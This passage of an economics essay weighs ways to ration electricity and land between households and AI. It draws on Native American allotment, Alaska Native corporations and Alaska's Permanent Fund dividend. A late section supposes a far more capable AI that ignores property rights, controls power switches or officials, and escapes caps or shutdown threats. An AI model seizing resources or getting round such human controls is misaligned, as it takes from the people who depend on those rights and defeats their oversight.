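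| Cap on AI's use | $32,850 | Split up sites, hide what computers are doing, or move abroad | Inspect and meter all large computing sites |
| Public ownership | $1,350, plus any cost of bad management | Bribe officials to sell cheaply | Run power stations well and publish honest accounts |

These differences exist only because shortages are rare in the example. If supply were 100 units every day, all four designs would cost at least $32,850. In Korinek's model, machines multiply until they use up any spare resources, so there would eventually be a shortage every day, as on the cold days in the example.

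Giving households priority for electricity keeps their power on but does not limit their bills, so poor families would also need low prices or payments. Public ownership could provide both, but it would give control of people's land and energy to officials who might favour someone else.

A cap could protect jobs by keeping AI scarce, which may justify its drawbacks. Smith, on Noahpinion, expects a shortage of computing power to protect jobs in the same way. A quota of energy for households would not have this effect if AI could still expand elsewhere.

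Regulators would need to know who was running AI and how much of it. Irwin and colleagues point out that large cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses and whether it is for training models or running them. A company with its own computers could stay out of those records, but a large site would still be detectable from its power lines or heat.

### How Native Americans lost most of their land

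The United States tried to protect Native Americans by forbidding them to sell their land. Under the General Allotment Act of 1887, the government divided tribal reservations into plots, usually of 40 to 160 acres, for individuals. It held each plot in trust for 25 years, when the owner could use it but not sell it. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* reports that Native American landholdings nevertheless fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934.

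Two thirds of the loss, 60 million acres, was land that the government declared "surplus" after handing out the plots. FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)* says that the government paid tribes for some of this land and simply opened the rest to settlers. The foundation attributes another 27 million acres to later laws that weakened the ban on sales:

- From 1902, heirs could sell land they had inherited, and a single heir could demand the sale of a whole plot.
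- From 1906, the secretary of the interior could declare an owner "competent" and end the trust without the owner's consent or knowledge. The land then became taxable, and some owners lost it at auction over taxes they did not know they owed.
- From 1907, owners whom the government considered "non-competent" could sell before the ban expired, on terms set by the secretary.
- From 1908, the secretary could sell the plots of owners who had died.

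Many owners also sold their land legally after the 25 years ended, because they had no other means of support. The government had given them no farming equipment or training, and much of the land was unsuitable for crops.

These figures do not account for about 3 million acres, but they suggest that even a perfectly enforced ban on sales by owners would have prevented only about a third of the loss. It would not have stopped the government from taking the surplus. The earliest trusts were due to end in 1912, and Congress had begun making exceptions in 1902. The 1906 law also made new owners wait for citizenship until they received full title, so many of the people who depended on the ban could not vote on whether to keep it.

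### Shares that nobody could buy

Alaska Natives were in a stronger position when they negotiated their own settlement. Companies had found oil on Alaska's northern coast in the late 1960s and wanted to build a pipeline across the state. Blair (2016), in *Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations*, explains that this made it necessary to settle Native land claims. The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 gave Alaska Natives nearly $1 billion and about 45 million acres. In return, it extinguished their claims to more than 360 million acres, according to Fitzpatrick (2021), in *Alaska Native Lands and the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act (ANCSA)*.

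The land and money went to 12 regional corporations and more than 200 village corporations, with Alaska Natives as shareholders. A thirteenth regional corporation, for Alaska Natives living outside the state, received only money. Worl and Kendall-Miller (2018) write that Alaska Natives preferred corporations to a reservation because the corporations would have full title to the land and federal officials would not control it.

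The act banned shareholders from selling their shares for 20 years. Before the ban expired, Native leaders persuaded Congress to extend it until each corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. Shareholders also cannot use their shares as collateral for a loan, and creditors cannot seize them. A government document in the Reagan Library contains the objection that the original law had assured people they could sell at a fair price from 1991. But shareholders could still vote to allow sales, and Blair found that no corporation's shareholders had done so by 2016.

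*ANCSA at 35* (2007) suggests that the extension might be compared to the 1934 law that ended allotment, since both kept property in Native ownership. But the extension did so without federal trustees.

Keeping the shares did not make them valuable straight away. In *Alaska Natives and the "New Harpoon"*, Colt (2001) tested whether the regional corporations had given up profits to create jobs for their shareholders. He found that this was important at only three of them, while the others lost money without creating such jobs. The US Congress's audit office, GAO, reports in *Regional Alaska Native Corporations* (2012) that at least two went bankrupt. In 1986, Congress helped struggling corporations by letting them sell their tax losses to profitable companies elsewhere (*ANCSA corporations*).

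By 2010 the 12 regional corporations had revenues of almost $8.2 billion. The profits GAO lists average about $3,300 per shareholder, but range from about $700 at Sealaska to nearly $15,000 at Arctic Slope, which produces oil. The 1971 law reduces such differences by making each corporation share 70 per cent of its timber and mineral revenue with the others. Some corporations have also relied heavily on federal contracts, for which the law gives them special advantages.

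The thirteenth corporation received no land and no share of this revenue. It became insolvent in 2007, and the state dissolved it in 2013. This fits the idea that people are safer owning resources than money, but a lawsuit and a weak property market also contributed to its failure.

Profitable corporations did not guarantee their shareholders the essentials. GAO found that some homes in rural Alaska had no running water or flush toilets, and that food and heating were expensive in the villages. Residents got much of their food by hunting, fishing and gathering.

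The settlement also left out anyone born after 18 December 1971, unless they inherited shares. Alaska Public Media's *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (2021) describes a man who owned ten shares, all inherited from his mother. Corporations can issue shares to younger people, but only about a dozen of the roughly 200 had issued them. The number is growing slowly, and Alaska Business reports that Bristol Bay recently became the seventh regional corporation to admit descendants.

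Some new shares last only for the holder's lifetime and then return to the corporation, which can issue them to someone else. A quota of land or energy could work the same way. Everyone would receive a right to it at birth and nobody could leave that right to their heirs, so later generations would not have to depend on what their parents had kept.

### What owners lose when they cannot sell

A ban on sales can leave people unable to turn their property into money when they need it. An owner who becomes ill cannot sell to pay for treatment, and a bank will not accept the property as security for a loan. An Alaska Native shareholder who thinks a corporation is badly run can vote against its directors but cannot sell the shares and invest elsewhere.

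*Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2020) measured some of these costs on Native American reservations. When Congress ended allotment in 1934, it kept the plots still in trust from being freely sold but left others fully sellable. The economists used satellite images to compare plots with and without full title in the same neighbourhoods, usually within two miles of each other. The latest version of the paper finds that sellable plots are 13 per cent more likely to have been developed and have 35 per cent more land under cultivation. An earlier version estimated that full title would add between $973 and $4,765 to the value of an acre.

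They found three reasons for the gap. Owners of trust land have less access to credit, and farmers find it harder to combine several plots into one large farm. Ownership also splits among more and more heirs, because none of them can sell or borrow to buy out the rest. The average trust plot has 13 owners. A 40-acre plot on one reservation had 439 owners, a third of whom received less than five cents a year in rent.

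However, these comparisons measure how much people use the land, not who receives the income from it. Many of the plots that became sellable passed out of Native ownership, so even if a plot produces more wheat, the family that used to own it may not benefit.

Leasing can avoid part of the cost. Akee (2009) studied Palm Springs, California, where a 1959 rule change led Native landowners to start leasing land to housing developers or selling it. Over about 40 years, the number and value of homes on their land caught up with those on neighbouring land. But the new rules allowed leases of up to 99 years, and for someone who needs the land now, a lease that long is almost the same as a sale. Leases of a few years would give better protection but discourage building.

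Joint ownership may help too. A tribe does not split into more owners when a member dies, so a town or tribe might be able to hold reserved land for its members without producing hundreds of tiny shares. Dippel and colleagues found that tribally owned land was used more than private plots that could not be sold, but less than those that could. They do not claim to have shown that tribal ownership was the reason.

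### What kept Alaska's dividend going

The Native American and Alaskan cases suggest that a rule's survival depends on who can change it. Another Alaskan scheme, the Permanent Fund, tests several ways of making a rule last. In 1976, a year before oil began to flow through the pipeline, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into a fund. The government may invest the principal but cannot spend it. An ordinary law passed later pays residents an equal yearly dividend from the earnings:

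Total for dividends = ½ × 21% × the fund's income over the last five years

This comes to slightly more than half an average year's income. Nearly every resident, including children, gets a dividend, so nearly every voter has a reason to defend it. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it should spend some of the fund's earnings on government, and 83 per cent said no.

Alaska followed the dividend formula until 2016. Oil prices had collapsed, and the state government, which has no state income or sales tax, had a large deficit. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends, so each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. A family of four lost more than $4,000. The veto took the same amount from a poor family as from a rich one, although the poor family needed the money much more.

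A state senator and two former legislators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the formula did not bind the governor or legislature, because the constitution protected the fund's principal but not the dividend. Politicians have set the dividend each year since then. It was $3,284 in 2022, including a special payment for energy costs, and $1,000 in 2025. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, which then bought more than three times as much.

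Creating the fund early clearly helped, because Alaska's government had not yet grown used to spending all the oil money. Constitutional protection also worked, but only for what the constitution named. A government that wanted to guarantee people land or energy would have to put the right itself into the constitution, as well as the fund or agency behind it. It might be wise to guarantee only enough for essentials. Guaranteeing the full dividend in 2016 would have forced Alaska to raise taxes, cut services or use up its savings faster, and people might then have voted to repeal the guarantee.

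Independent administration provided only limited protection. A separate state corporation invests Alaska's fund, but it does not decide how much residents receive. Trustees can also neglect the people they are supposed to serve. In 2009 the federal government agreed to pay $3.4 billion to settle a lawsuit over its management of Native American trust accounts and land. Dippel and colleagues cite another economist's view that the federal agency in charge of allotment was mainly trying to increase its own budget.

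An elected board would give people more control, but only if they voted. Blair says many Alaska Native corporations offer door prizes to persuade shareholders to attend meetings or vote by proxy, because large corporations can struggle to get enough votes for a valid meeting.

Broad ownership preserved Alaska's dividend, but not at the level set by the formula. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising full dividends and repayment of the money withheld from earlier ones, but legislators went on paying less. The fund's earnings had become the state's largest source of general revenue, so a full dividend would have left less money for schools and other services that the dividend's defenders also wanted. Alaska is an easier case than AI might be, because its government still needed workers and spent most of the money it withheld on services for residents.

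### When the government cannot enforce the rules

All of these protections work only if someone can make powerful people and companies obey them. The history of Native American reservations suggests that having courts may not be enough. Treaties had guaranteed many tribes their land, but in 1871 the United States stopped making treaties with tribes and governed them by ordinary laws instead. In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override even a valid treaty and dispose of tribal land without the consent the treaty required.

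People who owned reserved land in a world of powerful AI could be in a similar position. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that their proposal works only if AI does not use its powers to take away people's property rights. If AI were only somewhat more intelligent than people, they think people might still control it by threatening to switch off its computers. If AI were far more intelligent, they think people would be like a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults.

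An electricity quota has no effect if nobody can stop an AI from taking the electricity. Household priority likewise fails if the AI controls the switches, and public ownership fails if it controls the officials. A cap would also fail against an AI already strong enough to ignore it, but a cap imposed earlier might prevent an AI from gathering enough computers and energy to become that strong. The other designs would do little to slow that growth.

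### The case for building more

Opponents of rationing would rather increase supply than divide up a shortage. High prices give companies a reason to build power stations, and limits on demand can remove it. In the winter example, enough extra power for the 15 cold days would prevent the $1,350 loss, so AI companies would gain by paying for that power themselves if it cost less than $1,350 a year. Under a permanent cap of 60 units, they could not use the extra power and would have no reason to pay for it.

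Slow approvals can also cause shortages, as PJM's closed queue for new power plants may have done. Approving plants faster could help households more than rationing would. If AI helped engineers develop cheaper energy, restricting AI now could leave people with less energy later.

This is a strong argument against a cap that applies even when there is no shortage, but a weaker one against giving households priority. A priority rule costs almost nothing if builders keep up with demand, because it is never used, and it keeps homes heated if they fall behind for a few winters. It also gives data-centre companies a reason to invest in batteries or spare power stations, since they might have to switch off.

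The supply of land is harder to expand than the supply of electricity. Farmers can raise yields and builders can put more homes on each acre, but a town cannot easily replace good farmland once a company has covered it with buildings. Governments could therefore reserve land more strictly than electricity, and release some of it later if people turn out not to need it.
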